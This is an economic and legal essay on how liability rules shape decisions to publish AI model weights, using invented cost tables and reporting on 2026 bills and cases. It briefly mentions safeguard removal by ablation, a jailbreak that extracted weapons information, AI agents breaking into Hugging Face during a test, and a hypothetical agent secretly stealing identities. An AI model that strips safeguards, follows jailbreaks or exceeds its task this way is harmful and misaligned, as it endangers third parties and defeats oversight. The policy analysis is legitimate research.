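# How Liability Rules Shape the Decision to Release AI Model Weights: An Economic Analysis

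## What problem is liability for released model weights meant to solve?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, often hundreds of billions of them, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. After training, the developer must decide whether and how to release it. The developer can withhold the model or offer closed access, in which customers use the developer's own service and the weights stay private. It can also choose staged release, giving some users access before others, such as security teams before the public. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. This last option is called open weights, whatever the licence terms.

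Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, strips out its safety training and uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The police never find the criminal, so the hospital has nobody to sue except, perhaps, the developer. Lawyers ask whether that claim would succeed. Economists who study law ask whether the developer would have tested more, released later or kept the weights private if it had expected to pay, and whether society as a whole would have been better off.

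### What open release changes

Once one copy of the weights is public, further copies cost almost nothing. Open licences usually let each recipient pass the model on. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a similar tradition in ordinary software, where open-source licences let users study, modify and redistribute programs. Use of a model can therefore spread very widely without the developer making, selling or shipping anything more.

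People who hold a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training can be undone either by training the model a little more on examples of compliance or by ablation, which means finding the internal activity that produces refusals and deleting it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists ablation as a weakness of open-weight models, along with jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. It describes how Mindgard, a British security firm, jailbroke Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and got dangerous information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons. People jailbreak closed models too, so the case is weaker evidence about openness than it looks. But a developer that controls access can respond by blocking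 the technique and suspending the account, while one that has released the weights can publish a repaired version, which users don't have to install.

Releasing a model's weights is permanent. Slater counts this as a benefit, because a developer that changes direction cannot take the model away from people who have built on it. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, every copy already downloaded also keeps working.

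Finally, the developer does not see how people use the model, because a model running on a user's own machine sends nothing back. This privacy is much of the appeal for anyone with confidential data, but it also makes supervision harder. 葉 reports this concern, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* raises it in its headline.

In economic terms, releasing weights mostly changes when a developer can reduce the risk of harm. A developer offering closed access can do some of this work before launch and more afterwards, as it learns how people misuse the model. A developer of open weights has to do nearly all of it before release, by filtering the training data, testing for dangerous abilities, making safeguards harder to remove, or deciding not to publish. If liability makes open release safer, it will do so mainly by influencing these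 earlier choices.

Slater objects to treating openness as a measure of danger, arguing that open projects can test and document their models as carefully as anyone, that many harms depend on where and how people deploy a model, and that legal duties should follow what each party knows and controls. Slater thinks lawmakers often forget this because they picture one company that makes a product and governs its use. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, for example, originally required every operating system provider to collect users' ages, including volunteer projects with no user accounts. Legislators then revised it to exclude software under licences that allow copying and modification. Slater's principle seems right for everything that happens after release, but it gives less guidance on the release decision itself, when the developer still has full control of the model and is choosing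 whether to give it up.

The value of openness is in doubt among companies as well as regulators, and the companies on both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. In the summer of 2026, more than 250 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter arguing that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and contribute to security. 葉 reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops closed models, doubts the security claim and thinks open weights are more likely to weaken security.

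### The liability rules and their economic aim

An externality is a cost or benefit that lands on someone who had no part in the decision: a household that holds a loud party until three in the morning has the fun, and the neighbours lose the sleep. Harm from open weights is often of this kind. The hospital in the example never dealt with the developer and had no chance to bargain for a safer model. The developer's own return from publishing, in reputation, recruits or customers for related services, need not shrink much when a stranger gets hurt. If it looks only at its own accounts, it may spend too little on safety and publish some models that it should have held back. Liability is a way to make the developer internalise the harm, that is, to bear it as a cost of its own. (Open release has external benefits as well, gains to other people that bring the developer no revenue, and a rule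 that ignores them can err in the opposite direction.)

Courts can impose that cost under different rules. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message pays, but a careful driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning does not. Under strict liability, the injurer pays no matter how careful it was. For example, a demolition firm pays if its blasting cracks the house next door, even if it took every reasonable precaution.

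Products liability law makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the injuries that the defect causes. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Senator Josh Hawley gives the example of a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. In the United States, this law combines the other two rules, strict liability and negligence. Courts apply strict liability to an item that left the factory different from its design, such as a toy with a cracked axle. When the complaint is about the design itself, they commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to a negligence test. Every faithful copy of a set of weights is identical, so claims over a published model would nearly always concern its design or the warnings that came with it. Calling a model a product would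 therefore not automatically make its developer strictly liable.

What should any of these rules achieve? Guido Calabresi, a founder of law and economics, gave the standard answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970): reduce the sum of what accidents cost and what avoiding them costs. For a release decision it helps to split the cost of avoidance in two:

social cost = expected harm + cost of precautions + forgone benefits

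Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Forgone benefits are the gains people miss when they don't get a model or a form of access to it. The figures below are in millions of dollars and are invented for a model that would bring society gains of 100 if its weights were open and 60 if access were closed.

| Release decision | Expected harm | Precautions | Forgone benefits | Social cost |
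|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, no testing | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open weights, moderate testing | 25 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Open weights, exhaustive testing | 15 | 30 | 0 | 45 |
| Closed access, moderate testing | 5 | 10 | 40 | 55 |
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The best choice here is open release after moderate testing, even though it leaves $25 million of expected harm. Exhaustive testing would prevent another $10 million of harm but cost an extra $20 million. Closed access prevents all the harm but is the worst choice in the table. If the harm from open release were three times as large and nothing else changed, the three open options would total $150 million, $85 million and $75 million, and closed access would be the best choice at $55 million. An ideal liability rule would lead the developer to the best choice in either case, without a regulator having to make it. Nobody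 has good estimates of these quantities for a real frontier model, and a fair part of the disagreement over open weights is about which case is closer to reality.

The table leaves out damages because a payment from developer to victim moves money without changing the total. Lawyers' fees aside, damages affect the total only when people act differently because they expect to pay, an effect called deterrence. Compensating the victim is a separate purpose, and a policy can serve one without the other. A fine that goes to the treasury can deter harm, but it doesn't compensate the victim. Health insurance pays for the injured cyclist's treatment but does nothing to deter the driver from texting.

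Deterrence also depends on holding the right party liable. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, list seven considerations for designing AI rules, including placing responsibility on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the hospital case, that might be the developer, whoever stripped the safeguards and republished the model, or the hospital itself if it had ignored a security update. The criminal could have prevented the harm at no cost, but the threat of damages does little to deter someone nobody can find. Much of the interest in suing developers comes from this difficulty. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that interventions further upstream are blunter, and a rule aimed at the developer affects every use of the model, including harmless ones.

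### The law in late 2026

No federal statute in the United States determines who pays when an AI model causes harm. By default, state common law applies, meaning rules that judges have developed case by case, and the most important of these is negligence. A victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. When a model's weights are open, someone else has often altered the model and then chosen to misuse it, and courts have barely begun to consider whether the developer's duty covers the resulting harm. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that existing laws may apply to recent break-ins by AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), but that the country should expect "a lot of confusing case law" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). One such break-in has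 already led to a lawsuit in California, but the plaintiffs are seeking an injunction, not money, so the case is unlikely to clarify what a developer owes its victims.

Curl and Rozenshtein count over 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Most dealt with subjects other than liability for released weights, such as deepfakes and biased decision-making. The statutes aimed at frontier models, the most capable ones, mainly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. Neither gives an injured person a claim for damages, though a plaintiff could cite a published framework as evidence of what the developer thought reasonable.

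Congress may displace some of these laws. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would require large developers to disclose and address catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that target model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft that emerged in September would override state AI laws, impose a federal duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

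The push for liability in the Senate that month had a more specific cause. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. He spoke at a 30 September hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models and argued that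 it would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks, which is the deterrence argument in its simplest form.

Hawley had announced a bill the day before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the plan would hold AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill is called the AI Agent Accountability Act, and the Democrat Chris Murphy is its co-sponsor. Accounts differ on whether the senators had introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, still described it as planned a day later.

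葉 gives the fullest account of the bill's terms. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. "Reasonable" and "should have known" are terms from negligence law, and a plaintiff could prove negligence more easily than recklessness, which usually requires proof that the defendant consciously ignored a risk. Ohm urged senators to go further and adopt strict liability where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

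It is unclear how any of this would work for open weights. In the Hugging Face incident, one company both developed and operated the agents. With open weights, the developer and operator usually have no relationship, and a third party may have written the software that turns the model into an agent. The terms that 葉 reports do not settle whether the publisher of the weights would count as that agent's developer, or whether a safeguard is reasonable if any user can remove it.

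Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. It would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their AI agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The White House has preferred voluntary commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding", but it will soon face a less friendly Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare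 AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims across the European Union get evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and each member state's national law still governs such claims. A revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires no proof of fault, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

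Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, say the recent break-ins by AI agents exposed gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, says the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, is enough. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. The threat of a fine may make developers more careful, but a company hacked by an AI agent would still have to recover its losses under other law.

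## Do strict liability and negligence reach the decision to release?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its later chances to prevent harm, so its most effective precaution may be to keep the weights private. Whether a liability rule gives it enough reason to do that depends on the distinction between care and activity in the economics of accidents. Care is how safely someone does something, and activity is whether, how often or how widely they do it. A motorist takes care by keeping to the speed limit and chooses an activity level by deciding how many miles to drive. Filtering the training data is plainly care. Publishing the weights looks more like activity, but lawyers disagree about that, and under negligence the developer's decision can depend on which view is right.

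### Care and activity in the standard model

Take care on its own to begin with. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose a $100 lock would remove a one-in-ten chance of losing $5,000. Leaving off the lock is negligent under the Hand formula because the lock costs less than the $500 expected loss it would prevent. Economists apply the formula to one precaution at a time, stopping when the next would cost more than the expected harm it would prevent. This minimizes the total cost of precautions and expected harm.

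Either liability rule can lead an injurer to minimize x + l(x), where x is its spending on care and l(x) is the expected harm that remains. Call the spending that does this x*. Under strict liability the injurer bears both terms, so it spends x*. If courts instead apply negligence and require x*, an injurer that complies pays only x*. One that spends less must also pay for the harm, which brings its total to at least x* + l(x*), so complying is cheaper. Some accidents still happen when the injurer spends x*, and the harm from these falls on the injurer under strict liability but on the victims under negligence.

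Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed why this remaining harm matters. The paper adds the activity level, y, and writes social welfare as

W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Here a(x, y) is what the activity is worth to the injurer after it has paid for care, and l(x) is now the expected harm from each unit of activity. Under strict liability the injurer pays y × l(x) in damages, so it keeps exactly W, and its best choices are also best for society. Under negligence, an injurer that meets the standard keeps a(x, y) and pays no damages. It keeps adding activity until one more unit is worth nothing to it, although it should stop once one more unit is worth less than l(x).

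For example, suppose a driver could make four trips this week, worth $10, $6, $3 and $1 after the costs of fuel and careful driving. Each trip imposes $2 of expected harm on pedestrians. The driver makes three trips under strict liability but all four under negligence, although the last is worth $1 and causes $2 of expected harm. Courts can partly correct this by demanding more care than x*, because extra care makes each trip safer and less attractive. Shavell shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best negligence standard is above x*. Strict liability still does better than negligence, which does better than no liability.

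This ranking assumes that victims can do little to protect themselves. When they can, no liability rule leads both injurer and victim to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss to do so. The choice of rule then depends on whose activity it is more important to control. For released weights, that seems fairly clearly to be the developer's, because a hospital contributes to the accident only by running computers and treating patients, and nobody wants less of that. Shavell similarly explains that courts hold keepers of wild animals strictly liable because the activity is distinctive and dangerous, and the people it threatens are going about their ordinary lives.

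Open release fits Shavell's model imperfectly. Shavell treats activity as something the injurer repeats, like driving another mile, whereas a developer releases a given AI model once and strangers then decide how much to use it. The argument still largely holds, because Shavell's model allows an activity level of zero, and a developer that expects to pay for every later misuse has a reason to choose zero. A more serious mismatch is that W includes the injurer's benefit and the victims' harm but omits gains to anyone else, which can be very large when weights are open.

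### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model and must choose between closed access and open weights. All figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars. Closed access would earn the developer 40, give other people benefits worth 10 and cause expected harm of 5. Open release would earn the developer 60, perhaps by bringing customers to its other services, give other people benefits worth 100 and cause expected harm of 80. The developer could reduce the expected harm from open release to 50 by spending 10 on testing and data filtering before publication.

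| Choice | Developer's earnings | Gains to others | Cost of care | Expected harm | Social total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed access | 40 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 45 |
| Open weights, careless | 60 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Open weights, careful | 60 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

Careful open release is best for society. Careless open release is negligent under the Hand formula because care costing 10 would prevent 30 of harm. The developer's choice depends on how much it expects to keep after paying for care and damages. We assume for now that courts applying negligence consider only precautions, that the closed service meets their standard, and that every victim can sue and collect.

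| Choice | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed access | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Open weights, careless | 60 | −20 | −20 |
| Open weights, careful | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With no liability, the developer releases the weights carelessly because that earns it 60. Under strict liability, careful open release would leave it with nothing (60 less 10 for care and 50 for damages), so it keeps the model closed and earns 35. Under negligence, it spends 10 on care, owes no damages, and earns 50 by releasing the weights. It would make the same choice if courts charged a careless developer only for the 30 of harm that care would have prevented, rather than for all 80, because careless release would then earn it only 30.

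Negligence therefore reaches the best outcome, while strict liability does worse than no liability, leaving society with 45 instead of 80. This reverses Shavell's ranking because, under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it does to others but receives none of the 100 in benefits that go to other people. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That holds if the developer receives the benefits, and Weil would use subsidies for those it does not receive.

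Suppose the gains to others were 20 instead of 100, perhaps because several comparable models are already free to download, and every other figure stayed the same. Careful open release would then be worth only 20 to society and careless release nothing, so closed access, at 45, would be best. The developer's payoffs don't include gains to others, so it would make the same choice under each rule as before. Under strict liability, it would keep the model closed, which is now the best outcome for society. Under negligence, it would still release the model openly with care, and society would lose 25 compared with closed access.

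The two options are equally good when others gain 45. In this example, negligence gives the better result if they gain more, and strict liability does if they gain less. Neither rule, as described so far, leads the developer to find out whether others gain more or less than 45.

A court could change this by applying the Hand formula to the release itself and treating closed access as the precaution the developer failed to take. Staying closed would avoid 45 of expected harm (50 less 5). If others would gain 100 from open release, staying closed would sacrifice 100 of net benefits, more than the harm avoided, so publishing is reasonable. If they would gain only 20, staying closed would sacrifice 20, less than the harm avoided, so publishing is negligent however thoroughly the developer tested. The developer would then have to pay for the harm, its payoff from publishing would fall from 50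 to zero, and it would choose closed access.

| Rule | Social total if others gain 100 | Social total if others gain 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 80 | 0 |
| Strict liability | 45 | 45 |
| Negligence, precautions only | 100 | 20 |
| Negligence, release judged too | 100 | 45 |

The last row assumes that courts make no mistakes and that they count gains to strangers as part of the burden. A court that counted only the developer's own sacrifice, which is 10, would find open release negligent in both cases, so the negligence rule would have the same effect as strict liability. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, weighs risk against the social utility of the defendant's conduct, which includes gains to strangers.

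Negligence can also affect release indirectly. If courts demanded precautions costing more than 20, the developer would earn less than 40 from open release and would choose closed access, even though no court had questioned the release itself. This is a cruder form of Shavell's argument for a standard above x*. But the same demand would also block the release that gives others 100, so courts would still need to know how large the gains to others are.

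### Would a court call the release itself careless?

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects that courts won't go that far. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil predicts that courts will be equally narrow with AI, checking whether a developer used established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system given how little anyone knew about controlling it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that a developer that isn't confident in a model may do best to wait six months for better tools for understanding its inner workings, an option such an inquiry would miss. He wants liability to make waiting worthwhile.

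In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury hold a truck driver liable for taking a longer, prettier route to the grocery store, but rejects extending this reasoning to AI. Ramakrishnan particularly rejects an argument from a manuscript that Weil circulated in July 2026. Weil wrote that some failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, so there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken".

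Ramakrishnan answers that not releasing the model is such a precaution. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can be a lack of care in developing and releasing models, which seems a more natural description than "too much activity". Jurors wouldn't find the idea strange either. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, and the instruction doesn't mention care levels or activity levels. A developer that argued in its defense that nobody could have made the model safe would risk punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct.

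Early lawsuits give this some support. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer, sued over a model's dangerous behaviour, pleaded that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Defendants argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleged that its chatbot had encouraged him. But these are opening positions in a few suits, mostly about chatbots that companies ran themselves. They show which defences lawyers prefer, but not how a judge would treat a claim that a carefully tested model should have stayed closed.

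The plaintiff has an advantage in a case about open weights because the harm is foreseeable, even if the model's behaviour is unpredictable. Developers know that users can remove safeguards and that some of those users are criminals. The plaintiff can also point to closed access as a specific alternative that would have kept much of the model's value. A court that is reluctant to decide whether someone should have driven at all may be more willing to compare two ways of supplying the same model.

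The developer, for its part, could argue that it owed no duty. Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes throw out claims against an activity as such on this ground, often out of respect for social norms. But Ramakrishnan argues that while people accept that driving is dangerous, no norm permits the release of an AI system that may behave dangerously. That argument is persuasive for a chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide, but less so for open weights, because publishing software freely is a long and respected practice and hundreds of organisations have publicly defended extending it to models. Ramakrishnan also thinks it may often be desirable to publish a model with strong hacking abilities, if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

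The main authority on whether liability reaches the decision to release a product is *Lance v. Wyeth*, decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 2014. Catherine Lance took the diet drug Redux for several months in 1997 and died in 2004 of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Her mother claimed that the drug was so dangerous that Wyeth should never have sold it. She did not challenge the label, which prominently warned of the condition. Wyeth replied that Pennsylvania law allowed claims over a prescription drug's side effects only for impurities or inadequate warnings. The court disagreed and described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum that runs from warnings through stronger warnings to keeping a product off the market.

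This decision helps Ramakrishnan less than the broad language suggests. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania let the claim go forward without finding that Wyeth had been careless. It assumed the allegations were true because Wyeth had argued that the claim should fail even if they were. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2014) also judged the ruling narrower than it might seem. The allegation itself was extreme, namely that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits for every class of patient.

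Hardly any general-purpose model would fail such a test. In the example with small outside gains, careful open release still brings 80 in benefits for 60 in harm and care, so it is better than not releasing the model, though worse than closed access. A court that condemned only products with no worthwhile use would allow that release, and the developer would go ahead. The court in Lance also compared risks and benefits to the same group, patients, whereas a model can be excellent for nearly everyone who downloads it and still do great harm to people who never used it.

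Ramakrishnan also cites Bolton v. Stone, a 1951 English case in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Lord Reid remarked that if nobody can play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "then it should not be played there ...". His remark states the principle clearly, but the woman lost because the judges thought the risk too small to make the club negligent. So neither case shows a court ordering someone to pay because they should not have carried on an activity at all.

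A recent ruling points the other way. In the *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), patients who had taken an HIV drug alleged that Gilead had held back a safer one to protect its profits, but they conceded that the drug they took was not defective. In August, the Supreme Court of California held, with one justice dissenting, that Gilead had owed them no duty to bring the alternative to market sooner. The court worried that juries would second-guess complicated decisions about whether and when to pursue new products, and that the patients' theory had no clear limit.

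Much of the reasoning is specific to medicines, which must pass long trials and win approval. The plaintiffs also complained that Gilead had released something too late, whereas a plaintiff suing over open weights would say that the developer had released something too early or too freely. Still, the Supreme Court of California observed that decades of precedent limit a manufacturer's duty to supplying products free from defects, though it left open whether a wider duty might exist. Several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, and if its courts treated a model as a product, a plaintiff there might have to argue that openness is itself a design defect and that closed access is the safer design.

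Ramakrishnan seems right that negligence law does not forbid a court from judging the release, and Weil seems right about what most courts will do. Given the legal authorities so far, a developer could reasonably expect legal trouble if it published a model with grave dangers and little use. But the ordinary release decision depends on calculations such as whether strangers' gains come to more or less than 45, and a developer could not reasonably expect a court to work that out.

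### Which choices would a court examine?

Some of this disagreement is about labels. Ramakrishnan, citing Gilles's *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels* (1992), points out that many risky decisions can be described as a matter of either care or activity level. Someone who drives home exhausted at two in the morning is either driving carelessly or making a trip they should have postponed, depending on the description. Shavell had already noted that the label has no economic importance in itself. Injurers choose activity levels badly under negligence only because courts leave activity out of the standard of care, and they will choose badly on anything else that courts leave out.

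Courts leave some choices out of the negligence standard mainly because judging them would require too much information. To set an activity level, Shavell observes, courts would have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. They do consider activity when the answer is obvious, as when someone moves in beside an established nuisance and then sues over it. Some of a developer's choices would be much harder to judge than others.

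The number of models a developer releases is the closest parallel to miles driven. A lawsuit concerns one model and one injury, so if the developer tested that model properly, a court is unlikely to ask whether it needed to release twelve models that year instead of two. Even if courts judged every release correctly, thirty developers could each make a defensible release and together publish more than is good for society. *Strict Liability vs. Negligence in a Market Setting* (Polinsky, 1980) analysed how the two rules affect the number of firms in an industry. As Shavell reports the argument, too many firms would enter under negligence even if courts set the right output for each, because careful firms don't pay for the harm that remains.

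Model size is harder to classify. A larger model is usually more capable for both good and bad purposes, so a plaintiff could argue that a smaller one would have served most users at less risk. This argument resembles Weil's SUV example. A court would have to decide how much capability the public needs, and it would probably avoid that question unless the developer's own tests had shown a dangerous capability appearing above a certain size, in which case the plaintiff's real claim would be that the developer ignored a warning.

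Removing a particular capability is the easiest of these choices to treat as care. If a developer could have filtered detailed methods for growing dangerous viruses out of its training data, the plaintiff can name that step, experts can estimate its cost, and the court can compare the developer's practice with that of others. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and industry custom as strong evidence of negligence. Removal is harder to classify as care when the capability is more useful. A model that cannot find flaws in software is less useful both to attackers and to the people who fix those flaws, and a rule that required developers to remove that ability would in effect forbid them to publish a good programming model.

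A base model has had its initial training on text but not the further training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Users can undo refusal training cheaply. If most of the people who intend harm would do so, the training prevents little harm, and a developer that omits it may not be negligent under the Hand formula, even though skipping a familiar safety step looks careless. The plaintiff's stronger argument is then that the developer should not have published the weights in any form. So the less effective the available safeguards are, the more the case depends on whether a court will judge the release itself.

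A court judging negligence could easily overlook safety research. Shavell uses research as an example of something firms will underfund under negligence if the standard of care doesn't cover it. Weil makes this a central argument for strict liability in AI, where nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A court can hardly blame a developer for failing to invent a safety technique, though it can blame one for ignoring a technique that is already known. Under strict liability, the developer would gain from inventing one because it would have less harm to pay for. For open weights, the most valuable invention might be a safeguard that users can't remove.

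### How far would strict liability reach?

The economic argument assumes a rule that makes the developer pay for all the harm its release causes. A strict liability rule that a court or legislature might actually adopt would cover less of that harm.

American courts already apply strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that courts generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, and argues that they should stop requiring it to be uncommon. This requirement could matter a great deal for open weights, because only a few companies publish frontier models, while anybody can publish a modified copy of one and many people do.

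Legislators could settle by statute whether strict liability applies to release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would treat the development and release of frontier models as an ultrahazardous activity. Its findings state that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk and that a small number of companies carry on the activity for profit. Such a law would base liability on release itself, so a plaintiff would no longer have to prove that releasing the model was careless.

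Other proposals for strict liability would hardly affect open release. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill that would make a developer liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort (a civil wrong) if a person did it. The bill applies only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended the act or could reasonably have foreseen it. It is aimed at cases such as one where a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business and the agent secretly steals identities. A criminal who downloads a model to attack a hospital intends the result, so the developer would not be liable. If deliberate misuse makes up most of the 50 in expected harm from careful open release, the developer would face roughly the same choice under such a law as under negligence.

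Even a much broader liability rule would not cover some harms. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model and that Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care and releases a system that hurts people. Meta's release contributes to the injury, but no court would plausibly make Meta pay. Weil concludes that open release may need some direct regulation in addition to liability.

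Victims must also prove which model caused their injury. A company that runs its own service keeps records of use, while a copy on a criminal's computer may leave nothing to connect it with the attack. Ramakrishnan points out that this difference gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open release. In the worked example, suppose victims could always prove the connection under closed access but only a quarter of the time after open release. Expected damages under strict liability would fall from 50 to 12.5 for a careful open release and from 80 to 20 for a careless one. The developer would keep 35 from closed access, 37.5 from careful open release and 40 from careless open release, so it would publish the weights without testing, just as it would with no liability.

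Under negligence, with courts looking only at precautions, the same difficulty of proof has less effect on testing. Careless open release would earn the developer 40 after expected damages, while careful open release would earn 50, because a careful developer owes nothing. The developer would keep testing unless victims could prove the connection in fewer than one case in eight. But it would also keep publishing, even when others gained only 20 from the release.

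## What happens when a developer pays for the harms but does not collect the benefits?

Under strict liability, the developer of an open-weight model pays for the harm that strangers do with it but collects little of the benefit. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers does not have to pay the developer. Researchers study it for free, start-ups build products on it, and competitors can download it and learn from it. Courts have no way to make all these beneficiaries compensate the developer.

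This imbalance can make a developer abandon a release that would have been good for society. Write e for what the developer earns from open release after paying for care, h for the expected harm and g for the gains to others. Let e₀, h₀ and g₀ be the same quantities for its next best option, usually closed access. The developer wrongly abandons the release when

e − h < e₀ − h₀  but  e − h + g > e₀ − h₀ + g₀

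In the earlier worked example, strict liability made the developer $35 million worse off publishing the model than keeping it closed. The developer kept it closed, and other people missed out on $90 million in gains. Strict liability blocks a good release whenever publishing would leave the developer worse off but other people would gain more than the developer's shortfall. A developer whose model does little harm, or who profits enough from openness, has no shortfall and publishes anyway.

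### Hylton's case for negligence

Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, has built a general theory of tort law on this problem. Most activities impose costs on strangers and also benefit them. In *Duty in Tort Law* (2006), Hylton argues that strict liability suits activities whose external costs substantially outweigh their external benefits, that negligence suits those where the two are roughly equal, and that the law should impose no duty of care where the benefits are far larger.

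Under a negligence rule, a careful person pays nothing for the remaining harm to others but also receives nothing for the benefits to others. If the harm and the benefits are equal, they cancel out, and the person carries on the activity at the right scale. Strict liability makes the person pay for the harm but still gives them nothing for the benefits, so they do too little of the activity. A rule of no duty also spares people the cost of care, which works like a subsidy.

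Hylton presents this mainly as an explanation of what courts already do. Someone who keeps a lion in the backyard is strictly liable even if the cage is impenetrable, but some courts apply negligence to zoos, which pose a similar risk but benefit the public much more. Hylton (2024) adds in *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect* that courts have been similarly lenient about predator-control dogs and cattle in prairie states. Stein (2017) draws the related conclusion in *The Domain of Torts* that courts weigh costs against benefits when an activity benefits the public but not when the benefit is purely private.

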